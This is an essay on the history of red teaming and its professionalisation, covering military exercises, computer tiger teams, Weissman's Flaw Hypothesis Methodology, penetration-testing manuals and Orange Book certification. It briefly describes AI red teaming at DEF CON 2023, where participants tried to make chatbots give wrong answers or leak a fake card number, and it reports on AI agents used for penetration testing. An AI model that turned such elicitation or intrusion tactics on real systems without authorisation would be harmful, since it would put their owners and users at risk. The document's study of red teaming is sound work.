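# The professionalisation of AI red teaming: from craft practice to systematic science

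## What is red teaming, and what would make it a discipline?

Red teaming is attacking a system at its owner's request to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The system might be a war plan, a submarine fleet, a company's computer network or an AI model. The attackers, called the red team, play the adversary and report what they find to the owner.

Computer security and test flying both began with talented people improvising. Both later adopted written methods, measurements, records of past failures, qualifications and outside inspectors, some of which worked much better than others. AI red teaming is far younger, and people disagree about which of these changes it can make. That question is hard to discuss because "maturing" can mean two different things, so this section describes red teaming and then separates the two meanings.

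### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from Cold War simulations in which American military planners had a red team represent the Soviet Union and a blue team represent the United States. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, traces the term from those simulations to physical and computer security, and then to AI. In security, red teams try to get into a building or a network while blue teams try to keep them out.

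People practised red teaming before it had that name. Christopher Ingram, a US Army officer, begins *Advocatus Diaboli*, his Strategy Bridge review of Micah Zenko's 2015 book *Red Team*, with the devil's advocate of the 16th century, whose job was to argue against making someone a saint. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, describes a closer ancestor. During the Second World War the British could not easily tell how well their electronic countermeasures worked against German air defences. In 1945 they captured a German air defence command in Denmark intact, and that summer they flew a full-scale mock raid against it. The exercise was somewhat artificial, since no German fighters took part and most of the operators were inexperienced, but the British still learned a good deal about their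 own equipment.

One of the longest-running American red teams began in the early 1970s, when the US Navy set up a programme to look for weaknesses in its missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. Its staff had access to the details of the submarines, steady funding and freedom to criticise. They answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who had the power to order changes. The red team was still operating in 2003, and the Board attributed its long life largely to those arrangements.

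Most red teams have been less successful. The Board judged the Defense Department's record "mixed at best", and members of its task force recalled that they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams. A team that is too close to its sponsor starts guessing what the sponsor wants to hear, while one that is too distant becomes just another outside critic. Sometimes the sponsor doesn't let the red team win. Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game, was supposed to give the opposing force some free play. After hearing the concerns of that force's commander, the Board concluded that the organisers had controlled events so tightly that the game was more a demonstration than an experiment.

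Computer security had an early form of red teaming in the "tiger teams" that broke into computers on request. AI red teaming came much later and became famous through an event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2023. Thousands of people signed up to attack eight large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. According to CSET, the challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number.

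Definitions of red teaming vary in breadth. Zenko includes simulations, "vulnerability probes" and alternative analysis generally, but a reviewer for NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, warned readers that the term more commonly has the narrower meaning of looking at a problem from the adversary's side. The Defense Science Board also defined it broadly, counting devil's advocates and advisory boards as red teams. The US standards agency NIST, as reported by WTOP (2026), limits the term to a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems. Computing and AI inherited the narrow sense. AI red teaming therefore means deliberate attempts to make an AI model, or a product built on one, behave in ways its developer or the public would not accept, though what counts as AI red teaming is disputed.

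### Four ways to examine one chatbot

Red teaming is easy to confuse with three neighbouring activities. Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that customers can ask about their accounts.

A red team would play a thief trying to get a stranger's bank balance. One tester might claim to work for the bank, another might pose as the customer's worried son, and a third might spend an hour on small talk before asking. If an attack works, the team records what it did, how reliably the attack works and what a real thief would gain.

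A penetration test is an authorised attempt, within an agreed scope, to break into a computer system in order to find its flaws. Testers working on a bank's chatbot may try to reach the account database through the web server that hosts the chat window, and ignore what the chatbot itself can be persuaded to do. Their agreement with the bank allows them to attack that server but not the payment system. In computer security, penetration testing overlaps with red teaming, but a red team usually has more freedom, and the defenders usually get no warning.

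A benchmark is a fixed set of test items scored the same way for every system. The bank sends 500 written requests for other people's data to its own chatbot and to three rival products, and counts the refusals. Anyone can repeat this next month and compare the numbers. But the benchmark cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of when writing the 500 items.

An audit checks evidence against a stated requirement, and the auditor may never use the chatbot. Suppose the bank's policy requires a red team exercise before launch and a repair within thirty days of any serious finding. The auditor asks for the red team's report, the repair records and the dates.

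A bank could do well on the benchmark and the audit and still lose its customers' data to a patient thief, so the loose use of "red teaming" matters for law as well as for clarity. CSET argued that red teaming is one phase of a broader testing process, and that a legal duty to "red team" would be wide open to interpretation if regulators used the term to mean testing in general. The bank could then run its 500 questions and claim to have met the duty.

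A red team's success is also stronger evidence than its failure. If the team gets the stranger's balance, it has proved that it can be done, but if it fails, it has shown only that these people did not find a way with the time and ideas they had. How much that should reassure the bank depends on how good the team was and how it worked, which an outsider can't see when red teaming is a craft.

### A profession or a method

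A craft can mature by professionalising, which means gaining recognised training, entry requirements, a code of conduct and a claim to certain work. The sociologist Harold Wilensky gave the classic account in *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), where he studied the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. People begin to do the work full time, then set up a training school, which eventually becomes attached to a university. They form local associations and then a national one. Legal protection, usually a licence, and a formal code of ethics tend to come late. Wilensky attributed newer occupations' departures from this order to the struggles over power and status that occur in every occupation.

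Wilensky's main point was that very few occupations would ever gain the authority of medicine or law, and that calling every licence and certificate "professionalisation" hides what is really happening. Sixteen years later, in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) recalled with astonishment how many leaders of professional associations had read the article and asked for help in achieving professional status, which Wilensky declined to give.

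Wilensky argued that an occupation's claim to professional status depends on the kind of knowledge it needs. He thought this was the most original part of his argument, but readers mostly ignored it. If the knowledge is too general, laymen feel they already have it, and if it is too specific, someone can turn it into a routine and programme it. The claim is strongest when the knowledge combines what people can learn from books with what they pick up only by practising under supervision. This is awkward for red teaming, because the client no longer needs the expert for any step that has been written down and automated.

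Andrew Abbott's 1988 book *The System of Professions* centres on how professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning control of a certain kind of work and of how people understand the problems in it. Social workers and psychiatrists, for instance, struggled over who should treat the mentally ill. A new technology can create work that no profession yet controls, and a review also titled *The system of professions* gives the spread of computers as an example. Competing professions can also reach a settlement, as lawyers and accountants did. Abbott argues that abstract knowledge decides which professions survive. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008), Abbott says that any occupation can get a licence, as beauticians have, or write a code of ethics, as estate agents have, but only abstract knowledge lets an occupation redefine its problems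 and take over new ones.

The other way to mature is to become systematic. A systematic field needs repeatable procedures, so that a second team following the same steps gets much the same result. It also needs valid measurements, so that a better score means a safer system, and findings that accumulate, so that next year's team starts from what this year's team learned.

These two kinds of maturity often occur together, but one does not bring the other. Abbott's beauticians and estate agents show that an occupation can have the outward signs of a profession without a deep body of knowledge. Tarot card readers, whom Understanding Society lists among the borderline candidates for a profession, are a clearer case. They could found a college, set a hard examination and expel members who overcharge. They would then have most of what Wilensky's sequence requires, but their predictions would be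 no more accurate.

Red teaming can also follow a repeatable procedure without a profession behind it. In 1992 a Defense Science Board task force worried that American missile defence was paying too little attention to relatively simple countermeasures. In response, the missile defence agency of the time set up a standing exercise called the Countermeasures Hands-On Program. As the Defense Science Board described it, each mission brought in about half a dozen new people, mostly young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees, and deliberately excluded specialists. The participants received no classified information. Using ordinary machine tools and commercial electronics, they had to design a way to defeat an American defence system, and often to build it. By 2003 there had been more than a dozen missions, and several of the devices had been flight-tested. The programme therefore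 had a repeatable procedure and a physical test of its results, but it lacked the third element of a systematic field, because the Board could not tell whether the findings had made much difference to missile defence. The Navy's submarine programme did better in this respect, because the weaknesses it found in American submarines were also useful to the Navy's own submarine hunters.

Some red teamers doubt that either kind of maturity suits them. The Strategy Bridge reports that Zenko found practitioners "bristle" at the idea of best practice, and that he held that the work takes an oddball temperament. They have a point, because an enemy need not follow the manual, and a team that always does will miss what the manual leaves out. The Defense Science Board nevertheless recommended written procedures, a best-practice guide and teaching in the military colleges, though it expected the culture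 of the organisation under test to matter more than any attempt to institutionalise red teaming. I see no contradiction there, because a written procedure can set how a team agrees its scope, records its attempts and reports its results while leaving the choice of attack to its members.

Professionalising carries a risk for people who work for hire, including red teams, whose clients own the systems they attack. Wilensky concluded from data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers that an orientation towards clients undermines professional norms and control by colleagues.

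### Six changes and how to recognise them

Between them, computer security and aviation attempted six changes. Each has a test that a field either passes or fails.

| Change | The field has made it when |
|---|---|
| Written procedure | two teams that have never met can run the same test from the same document |
| Comparable measurement | a result from one team on one system means the same as that result from another team on another system |
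| Shared records of flaws and incidents | a tester can look up what testers elsewhere have found and what has gone wrong in use |
| Qualified people and firms | a buyer can check a tester's competence with a body that has the power to withdraw the qualification |
| Independent examination | people whom the developer can neither overrule nor silence examine the system and report on it |
| Certified products | a competent outside body attests that a particular version of a product meets a public standard, and withdraws the certificate when that stops being true |

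Procedure, measurement and records make a field systematic, while qualifications are part of making it a profession. Independent examination and certified products require outsiders with access and the authority to use it, which testers cannot create among themselves. People and products are certified as meeting a standard, while organisations are accredited as competent to do the testing or certifying.

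Passing a test shows that a change has happened, but not that it did any good. Some of the changes also depend on others. An examination for testers is of little use until there is an agreed body of knowledge to examine them on. A certificate can be no more informative than the measurements behind it, so if a field issues certificates before it can measure anything, they will show only that the paperwork was completed.

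Independent examination depends least on the others. The Defense Science Board noted that America's missile defence agencies had received plenty of "free red teaming" from people they had never hired. One was Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, who needed no licence or invitation to analyse photographic and other evidence of how Patriot missiles had performed in the 1991 Gulf War.

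## How did breaking into computers become a written method?

By the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, partly to save money. Guards and locked rooms could keep strangers away from the computers, but could not stop an authorised user from writing a program that took over the operating system and read other people's files. Tiger teams had been attempting such takeovers, and so far they had always succeeded.

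*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the conclusions of an expert panel convened by the Air Force. The panel knew of no tiger team that had failed to break in, even against systems whose owners had added security controls, but it doubted the value of the exercises. The results depended heavily on who was in the team, and an owner who repaired everything the team found could not be sure that no flaws remained. If a team did fail, the owner could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. The panel wanted designers to build security in from the start because it did not believe that anyone could patch it into an existing system.

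Irvine's *Security* gives an example of why testing alone cannot establish whether a system is secure. Suppose someone has hidden a user name and password, each eight characters long, in an operating system, and that together they unlock everything. A billion machines, each trying ten million combinations a second, would need about 10^14 years to try them all. Reading the code may not help either. In the 1960s, one tiger team told the developers of an operating system that it had planted something in their code, and the developers still could not find it.

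### The Flaw Hypothesis Methodology

Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation, an American software company, sat on Anderson's panel. In 1973 Weissman described a way of organising break-ins called the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology. Irvine and Levin credit it instead to R. R. Linde, who wrote penetration studies for the same company, in *Teaching Security Engineering Principles*. Weissman later set out the method in full for the US Navy in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995). By then the Orange Book, the Defense Department's criteria for rating computer security, required penetration tests for its higher ratings.

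Weissman wanted testers to look for flaws and forget about "booty". In the early 1980s a sensitive government agency challenged a team to reach a dummy file on a system that it considered well protected. The team found the flaws it expected within an hour and planted code to bypass the access controls. A small mistake in the code set a printer running out of control in front of the agency's observer, and the team had to fix the code from another terminal. The agency called off the exercise, convinced that it needed a serious assessment. Weissman concluded that hunting for a particular file makes testers spend time debugging a break-in when they could be finding more flaws.

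A test starts with a plan that specifies whether the testers will act as outsiders or insiders, whether they may run their own code on the system, and when they will stop. They might stop after a set time or number of flaws found, but in practice most tests end when the money runs out.

After studying the design documents, the team brainstorms hypotheses about possible flaws, attacking each part of the system in turn. Weissman lists ten places to look. Flaws already found in similar systems are among the best. An unclear design is promising too, since a protection mechanism that nobody can explain probably has holes. The team picks out the controls that everything else relies on, such as the program that checks passwords, and asks how an attacker could bypass or deceive them. Gaps often appear where unlike parts meet, for instance where a human operator gives commands to software, because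 nobody was responsible for designing the connection. The system may depart from its own security policy, or start up in a state that its designers assumed could not occur. It may also behave oddly when a user ignores a stated limit, for example by typing a nine-character name into a space for eight. The remaining places are the operators' habits, the tools and code libraries that the developers used, and ordinary programming mistakes. Weissman thought programming mistakes were unpromising because people make typing errors in no logical pattern.

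Each suspected flaw gets a one-page Flaw Hypothesis Sheet, which records how likely the flaw is to exist, how much damage it would do and how much work it would take to check. The team ranks the sheets, usually drops the low-priority ones and assigns the rest by expertise.

In the confirmation stage, testers run most tests on paper. A tester spends at most a few days on each sheet, reading code and documents to work out what the system would do. Weissman compared this to physicists' thought experiments. Live tests are for flaws that are complicated or depend on timing. They take a lot of work to prepare, and a successful one can crash the machine or destroy files, so Weissman advised running them on a separate copy of the system.

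The team meets daily to generalise from the flaws it has confirmed. Testers of one IBM operating system traced a simple coding error to a macro, a reusable piece of code that had copied the mistake into several places. Two minor flaws may also combine into a serious one. In an example from UC Davis' *Lecture 20* (2025), one flaw lets an outsider into an ordinary account and another gives any account holder full control of the machine.

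In the elimination stage, the team recommends repairs. For flaws that are impractical to fix, it suggests precautions outside the system, such as admitting only users with higher clearances. Repairs can introduce new flaws, so Weissman held that a repaired system needs to be fully retested.

### One flaw, start to finish

Weissman's sample sheet describes a flaw simple enough to follow through all four stages.

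| Field | What the tester records | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | a code for the flaw | SOCW-1 |
| Priority | likelihood and damage, each high, medium or low | high, high |
| Work factor | the effort needed to demonstrate it | low |
| Reference source | the document that suggested it | the manual for running the system securely |
| Vulnerability | the suspected weakness | the security officer's password may be one that the vendor set |
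| Attack strategy | a suggested way to check | try typical passwords, such as the vendor's name |
| Assessment | what happened | confirmed |

Vendors sometimes shipped systems with practice accounts for staff still active. A tester who knows this suspects that the security officer's account still has its original password. The flaw is likely, damaging and easy to test for, so the tester starts there. Testing the live system is quicker than reading code, so the tester tries several obvious passwords, gets in with "ADMIN" and has full control of the system.

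The sheet ends there, and a tiger team might have stopped there too. To generalise, the team would ask what else the vendor had left behind. Weissman mentions training accounts for system administrators, database controllers and operators, and each of those would get its own sheet. To eliminate the flaw, the team would tell the owner to delete all the training files and would then check that the old passwords no longer worked, so that the fix covered the whole class of bad passwords as well as the first one found.

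### What a test cost and what it found

Weissman recommended a team of about four, working for no more than six months, because the work is exhausting and productivity falls after that. The team should combine experienced penetration testers, people who know the target system, and "creative folks with bizarre ideas". Good testers are careful and persistent. They also have to be trustworthy and tactful, because they will learn secrets that could ruin a product and the vendor has good reason to be nervous about them. Weissman suggested including some of the vendor's own staff on the team.

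Experience suggested that such a team, working against one of the weaker classes of system, would fill in about 1,000 sheets, assess the 400 with the highest priority and confirm 50 to 100 flaws. The team would therefore fail to confirm at least three quarters of the hypotheses it checked, but would still find a flaw for every one or two person-weeks of work. Pfleeger, in *Computer Security from the Trojan Wars to the Present*, describes a similar scale, with three to six people working for three to six months, and calls the method cheap and systematic but variable in its results.

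These figures are rules of thumb, and they don't quite fit together. Weissman also estimated that one person could check 10 to 20 sheets a month. At that rate, the eight person-months allotted to confirmation in the model schedule would cover at most 160 sheets, well short of 400. Yields also varied widely. Weissman quotes a study of an IBM operating system whose testers found more than twenty flaws in under ten hours of work, and then kept finding one per person per hour. Either that system was exceptionally weak or its testers counted smaller problems as flaws.

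Weissman accepted that a penetration test cannot prove a system flawless, but thought it could put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. If four experts can't break in after six months, an amateur probably can't either. This is the best answer to Anderson, and it relies on the checkable assumption that strong testers find most of what other people would find.

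### From a Navy guideline to commercial manuals

Weissman's method was for evaluating a product before anyone relied on it. Companies also wanted to know whether outsiders could get into the networks they were already using, including by deceiving their staff. UC Davis describes one such test, which applied the same steps to people instead of code. The team hypothesised that nobody had properly warned new employees against giving out passwords. Posing as the computer centre, the testers telephoned recent recruits to give them a "security awareness briefing" and obtained their logins and passwords.

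Several manuals supply the practical detail that Weissman's four stages leave out. They include the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM), NIST's guide SP 800-115, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) and the Information Systems Security Assessment Framework (ISSAF). The table is based on UC Davis's assessment of them.

| Manual | What it standardises | What it leaves to skill |
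|---|---|---|
| OSSTMM | what to examine: five channels, including people, buildings, wireless signals and data networks, with 17 modules for analysing each | using one flaw to find others like it |
| NIST SP 800-115 | a cycle of planning, discovery and attack, in which each attack informs further discovery, with reporting throughout | most of the detail, because the guidance is generic |
| PTES | seven phases, described in detail, from agreeing the scope to writing the report | using one flaw to find others like it |
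| ISSAF | preparation, assessment, and a final step of reporting and removing the testers' tools | using one flaw to find others like it |

All four manuals deal with what the testers and the client must agree before the test, known as the rules of engagement. These cover the scope and limits of the test, its legal basis and how the team will report. An unauthorised break-in is a crime, and a test on a working network can harm people who never agreed to it. Even a simple scan to see which machines are connected can overload a service. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a university's live network. The rules named the parts of the network in scope and banned destructive actions. The university's disclosure policy gave the testers legal protection, and there was a procedure for stopping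 the test if something went wrong.

The manuals therefore made the scope, order and reporting of penetration tests much more uniform, and a client can know all three in advance. The testers' reasoning during the test is harder to write down. Three of the four manuals give little emphasis to generalising, the step that turns one team's discovery into knowledge another team can use.

### Would another team find the same flaws?

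Two teams using the same manual may still find different flaws. Surprisingly few studies have tested this by comparing different testers or techniques on the same system.

For *A Case Study of Software Security Red Teams at Microsoft* (2020), Smith, Theisen and Barik interviewed 17 people from five of the company's red teams. The engineers came from diverse backgrounds and did specialised work while remaining agile. They imitated real attackers closely, within reasonable limits, and had a substantial effect on Microsoft's security practices. Interviews can show how such teams work, but not whether two of the teams would have found the same weaknesses.

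Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, came closer to an experiment. They applied four techniques to OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Two used automated tools, one to scan the source code and one to attack the running program. The other two relied on people. In systematic testing, testers wrote test cases from a published security standard and carried them out. In exploratory testing, 62 students each spent three hours attacking the system however they liked.

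Scanning the source code found the most flaws, but exploratory testing found more severe ones, and every technique found flaws that the other three missed. Austin and colleagues had found the same lack of overlap about a decade earlier on smaller medical systems. In their study, automated tools found more flaws per hour than people did, but in the later study people matched or beat the tools. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of code-scanning tools, warns that penetration testers can overlook simple problems that a tool would catch.

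Thirteen student teams independently wrote test cases from the same standard. They produced more than 390, but many were duplicates because the teams generally chose the easier security concepts. The researchers kept 86 and wrote another 45 to widen the coverage. Two people still carried out each test separately, and a third decided when their results differed. The shared standard mostly led the teams to agree about the easy things, though these were students working on a single system, and professionals might have done better.

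Lin and colleagues had ten professionals attack the same university network of about 8,000 machines, with the same instructions and starting equipment. Each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. Together they found 49 different valid flaws, but individual testers found between 3 and 13. Most testers found two particular flaws, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Time spent actively typing did not predict success.

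A client who had hired only one of the most productive testers would have learned of about a quarter of the known flaws and missed at least 36 that others found. This weakens Weissman's assumption, because a strong tester's failure to find a flaw is little evidence that a different person would also miss it. The study somewhat exaggerates the problem, since nobody could cover 8,000 machines in ten hours, and the work of a team of four with six months would overlap more. But many commercial clients buy an amount of testing closer to ten hours than to two person-years.

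Ranking the testers was difficult too. Lin and colleagues call judging the quality of a penetration test "inherently subjective". Their scoring formula added technical difficulty to severity, and deliberately rewarded harder attacks more than ordinary practice does. Two testers found 13 flaws each. One came top overall because the attacks were harder. The other finished well behind, though a client who cared only about damage would have preferred this tester, who had the highest severity score.

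Neither study compared people who had a manual with people who did not, so neither shows how much a written method helps. The closest comparison comes from the AI agents that Lin and colleagues ran on the same network, where they could change the procedure and keep the same tester. They ran GPT-5 in three frameworks that organised its work differently. It scored 53 in their own framework, ARTEMIS, 39 in Codex and 19 in CyAgent. With a different set of models, ARTEMIS scored 95, better than nine of the ten professionals. These results suggest that both the procedure and the tester matter a great deal, but the evidence is thin because each combination had one run and a framework supplies memory and parallel workers as well as instructions. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

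The experiment also gives some support to Wilensky's point that experts lose control of work that someone can turn into a routine. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester, and the agents were especially good at working through a network systematically. They were worse than people at telling real flaws from false alarms, and they struggled with programs that needed a mouse and a screen.

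People who taught the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology never expected it to replace skill. In 2001 Irvine and Levin, who used it in a course at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, argued that students learn to design secure systems as they would an art, through apprenticeship and practice. Security engineers had no equivalent of the procedures that bridge builders use to reliably turn engineering principles into safe bridges. Irvine and Levin compared their students to jazz musicians, who need some music theory but can't learn to improvise from theory alone. So they had students take a flawed system apart in teams, and the instructor used a first-day questionnaire to help give each team the right mix of skills. They called the methodology a useful framework but "not a formula for completeness". UC Davis was still teaching it in 2025, and warned that it depends on the ability of the people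 who think up the flaws.

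## What happened when governments certified computers as secure?

Penetration test results depend so heavily on the testers that they are a poor way to compare two products. In the 1980s the US Defense Department tried an alternative, in which government experts graded commercial computer systems against a published standard so that buyers could choose by grade.

The idea of certifying computers as secure grew out of the 1970 Ware report, by a Defense Science Board task force chaired by Willis Ware. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes the problem facing the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to keep a mission secret. The command wanted to plan both kinds of mission on the same computers, which people without security clearances would also use. The task force concluded that nobody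 could make this safe with the technology of the time, and that ordinary commercial software was unlikely to help.

Anderson's panel responded in 1972 with a design goal called a reference monitor. This is a part of the operating system that checks every attempt to access information, resists tampering and is small enough for people to analyse completely. The Air Force tried to build one into Multics, an operating system designed with security in mind, but the funding had collapsed by 1976. Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, then changed the strategy so that the Department would publish criteria for commercial products to meet, instead of relying on contractors to build secure systems. A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) opened in 1981 to evaluate the products, and it published the criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983.

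### Seven classes, from D to A1

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), the second edition of the Orange Book, offered buyers a "yardstick" for how far they could trust a system with classified information. A 1982 draft, and a speech that year by Roger Schell, deputy director of the department's Computer Security Center, had named systems that seemed likely to fit each security class.

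| Class | What it demanded | Likely candidates in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | nothing: the system failed to reach a higher class | products that nobody had evaluated |
| C1 | users can keep others from accidentally reading or destroying their files | Unix and most other mature operating systems |
| C2 | tighter control of access, and records of who did what | RACF, ACF2 and Top Secret, which added security controls to an IBM system |
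| B1 | labels such as "Secret" on files, and rules that no user can waive | a modified version of Honeywell's GCOS 3 |
| B2 | a design structured so that evaluators can analyse it | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon |
| B3 | testers find no design flaws and only a few correctable coding flaws | the version of Multics that the Air Force never finished |
| A1 | the same features as B3, plus mathematical analysis of the design | SCOMP, a secure Honeywell minicomputer, and three other projects |

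B1 brought the largest change in what a system did. In the C classes, users decided who could read their files. From B1 upwards, the system also compared each file's label with the user's clearance and enforced two rules. A user could not read a file labelled above that clearance, and a program could not write to a file labelled below the level at which it was running. The second rule guards against malicious software. Without it, a text editor run by someone with a Top Secret clearance could secretly copy a Top Secret file to where a colleague with a lower clearance could read it.

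A program can also leak information without writing to a file, such as by slowing the computer down and speeding it up in a pattern that another program can time. Developers aiming for the highest classes had to search for these "covert channels" and estimate their capacity. The Orange Book considered a rate of 100 bits per second high, because many terminals ran at about that speed, and considered rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings.

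The higher classes required different evidence as well as different features. Evaluators mostly tested whether the security features worked in the lower classes, and relied more on analysis of the design in the higher ones. Even an A1 system still had to withstand a penetration test by people who had studied its source code, but this was one requirement among many.

### What the grades came to mean

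IBM's RACF had been a candidate for C2, but in 1984 the evaluators rated it C1. The reason is not in the surviving documents, but people at the time pointed to a requirement that a new file must not contain leftover data from a deleted one, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the system down too much. ACF2, which included this control, received a C2 rating at about the same time.

IBM could have foreseen that problem by reading the Orange Book, but other disputes arose over wording that the vendors thought they understood. A C2 system had to control access to "named objects" such as files. One dispute was over whether these included the channels that running programs use to pass messages to each other. Another was over whether the login rules applied to operators in the machine room, who could pick up printouts without logging in.

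In 1985 the centre opened an online forum for questions like these, and by 2000 evaluators and vendors had posted more than 2,500 entries. Lipner illustrates the evaluators' outlook by quoting a 1988 entry that in effect defined "security relevant" as whatever the evaluators felt might matter to security.

Most of the people who wrote and reviewed the Orange Book's criteria had worked on computer security since the 1970s and shared a vocabulary. The teams who applied the criteria had to work from the text. Real examples would have shown them how strict each class was meant to be, but the centre had removed these from the later drafts. The Orange Book fell short as a written procedure because a vendor's experts and the government's could read the same page and grade the same product differently.

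By the mid-1980s, evaluators were also insisting on more design documentation than the modest amount the Orange Book required at C2 and B1, because they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to judge them. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own engineers did not use. Evaluators also required one company to have internal barriers against untrusted software and users on a computer that was used only for administration and had neither.

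Much of this account gives the vendors' side. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book while working for Digital Equipment, one of the companies that sought high ratings. But he checked his memories against the forum's archive and other records, and reports that "more than a few" were wrong.

### Too few buyers

The centre expected vendors to start at C2, add labels to reach B1 and then do the serious work at B2 and above. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed an evaluation at B2 or higher. Digital cancelled its own high-security system that year because it thought the market was too small. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, a form of Unix, but gave it to Walker's consulting company instead of continuing to sell it.

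Government was too small a customer to change how the industry built its products, and commercial buyers did not want labels and compulsory rules. Even the armed forces found them hard to use. The Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment showed that a system built on this security model was almost unusable for email between people with different clearances. A likely reason is the rule against writing downwards. An officer who has just read a Top Secret message cannot send even a harmless unclassified reply, because the system cannot tell whether the reply contains a secret. Designers exempted certain "trusted" programs from the rules to get around this, but the exemptions undermined the mathematical guarantee that had justified the model.

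The centre lowered its ambitions. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information. Evaluations increased, reaching 17 in 1994. Because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, a government office was almost certain to buy a C2 system. The Department had wanted computers that could keep secrets from some of their own users, but most of the evaluations were of ordinary computers. Lipner's figures include 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some of them repeats for new versions of a product, and only 15 were at B2 or above.

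### The Common Criteria

The American centre evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries set up schemes of their own, and companies selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through evaluation twice. In 1999 governments signed up to a shared replacement, the Common Criteria. It covers far more than operating systems. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, mention dustbins that identify a household so that the council can bill it by volume. (This is Ross Anderson of Cambridge University, not the Anderson who led the Air Force's panel.)

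By then people outside the vendors had begun to look for flaws in commercial products and demonstrate them in public. According to Lipner, their work showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. Lipner gives no figures, and cites a 2008 talk at the scheme's own conference. Popular products are also more likely to be certified and to attract attackers, which could hide a real benefit of certification.

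The governments running the scheme nevertheless concluded that examining products in detail, with all the design documents this required, had brought no benefit. They replaced it with narrow lists of security features and tests of whether those features work. In 2014 the scheme's American branch said that broad evaluation of operating systems, the core of the Orange Book, was not worth its cost.

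The narrower tests should be easier to repeat, since two laboratories can follow the same list, but they also measure less. A laboratory can confirm that an account locks after five wrong passwords without learning whether the program that displays pictures has a flaw.

### Who chooses the evaluator?

The NSA ran the Orange Book evaluations itself. Under the Common Criteria and under FIPS-140, a US standard for encryption equipment, the vendor instead picks a commercial laboratory. A vendor will naturally prefer one that works quickly and asks few questions. The designers of both schemes saw this danger, so a government body issues the certificate and can withdraw a bad laboratory's licence. But the government body relies mainly on the laboratory's report, and Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. Laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

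The vendor of the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers type their card PINs, advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The standard required such terminals to detect or resist devices that record PINs, yet the i3300 had a compartment at the back with room for one. Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, and nobody would give them the report. They later learned that a licensed laboratory had done the work without involving any government body that could issue a certificate. The British payments industry called these terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", but vendors still claimed certification.

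A genuine certificate can also cover the wrong thing. The IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device that stored encryption keys for banks, earned the highest rating under FIPS-140. The evaluators examined its protective mesh, its temperature and X-ray sensors and its encryption, but not the software that was supposed to prevent any one person from obtaining the most sensitive keys. In 2001 researchers found a flaw in that software that let them extract the keys without touching the mesh.

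Ware's task force had anticipated this. It wanted experts to check the design, then each installation and its operators' procedures, and then to check again as circumstances changed. The Orange Book rated only designs, and warned that a rating did not approve a system for any particular use. Inside the Defense Department, officials had to make a separate decision about each installed system. Other buyers had the design ratings but no reliable equivalent of the later checks. Visa and MasterCard test some installations but keep the results private.

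Keeping evaluation reports secret can hurt people who had no part in the certification. When money disappears from a customer's account, the bank may cite the certificate as evidence that the customer was careless or is lying, but it often withholds the report that would show what the evaluators left out. Murdoch and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be entirely free to choose the laboratory when other people must rely on its work.

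Experience with the Orange Book suggests that taking that choice away would not be enough. Government evaluators had nothing to gain from an easy pass, but delays did them little harm, and they kept asking for more.

Certification has a better record of getting vendors to include basic security features. Most major vendors sought C2 ratings, and the features that C2 required, such as control over who can open a file, are now common. Lipner considers this the stronger case for the Orange Book, but he leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway, and he thinks the harm outweighed the good. Even if every vendor adopts the same access controls, attackers can still get in through coding mistakes that those controls do not address. Certification may therefore be a reasonable way to make vendors include a known protection, even if buyers can learn little from it about how hard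 a product is to break.

### Proof instead of testing

A1 pointed towards assurance by mathematical proof, which can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A billion machines could not find Irvine's hidden user name and password by guessing, but their presence would be an obstacle to proving that the system admits only the users on its list.

At A1, however, the mathematics covered only the design. Developers had to write a formal model of the security policy, prove it consistent, and show that a formal description of the design agreed with it. They then had to argue informally that the code matched the description. This gap matters because a correct design does not guarantee correct code, as Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. Early drafts of the Orange Book had a further class, A2, with proofs that extended to the source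 code, but the final version discussed this only as a future possibility.

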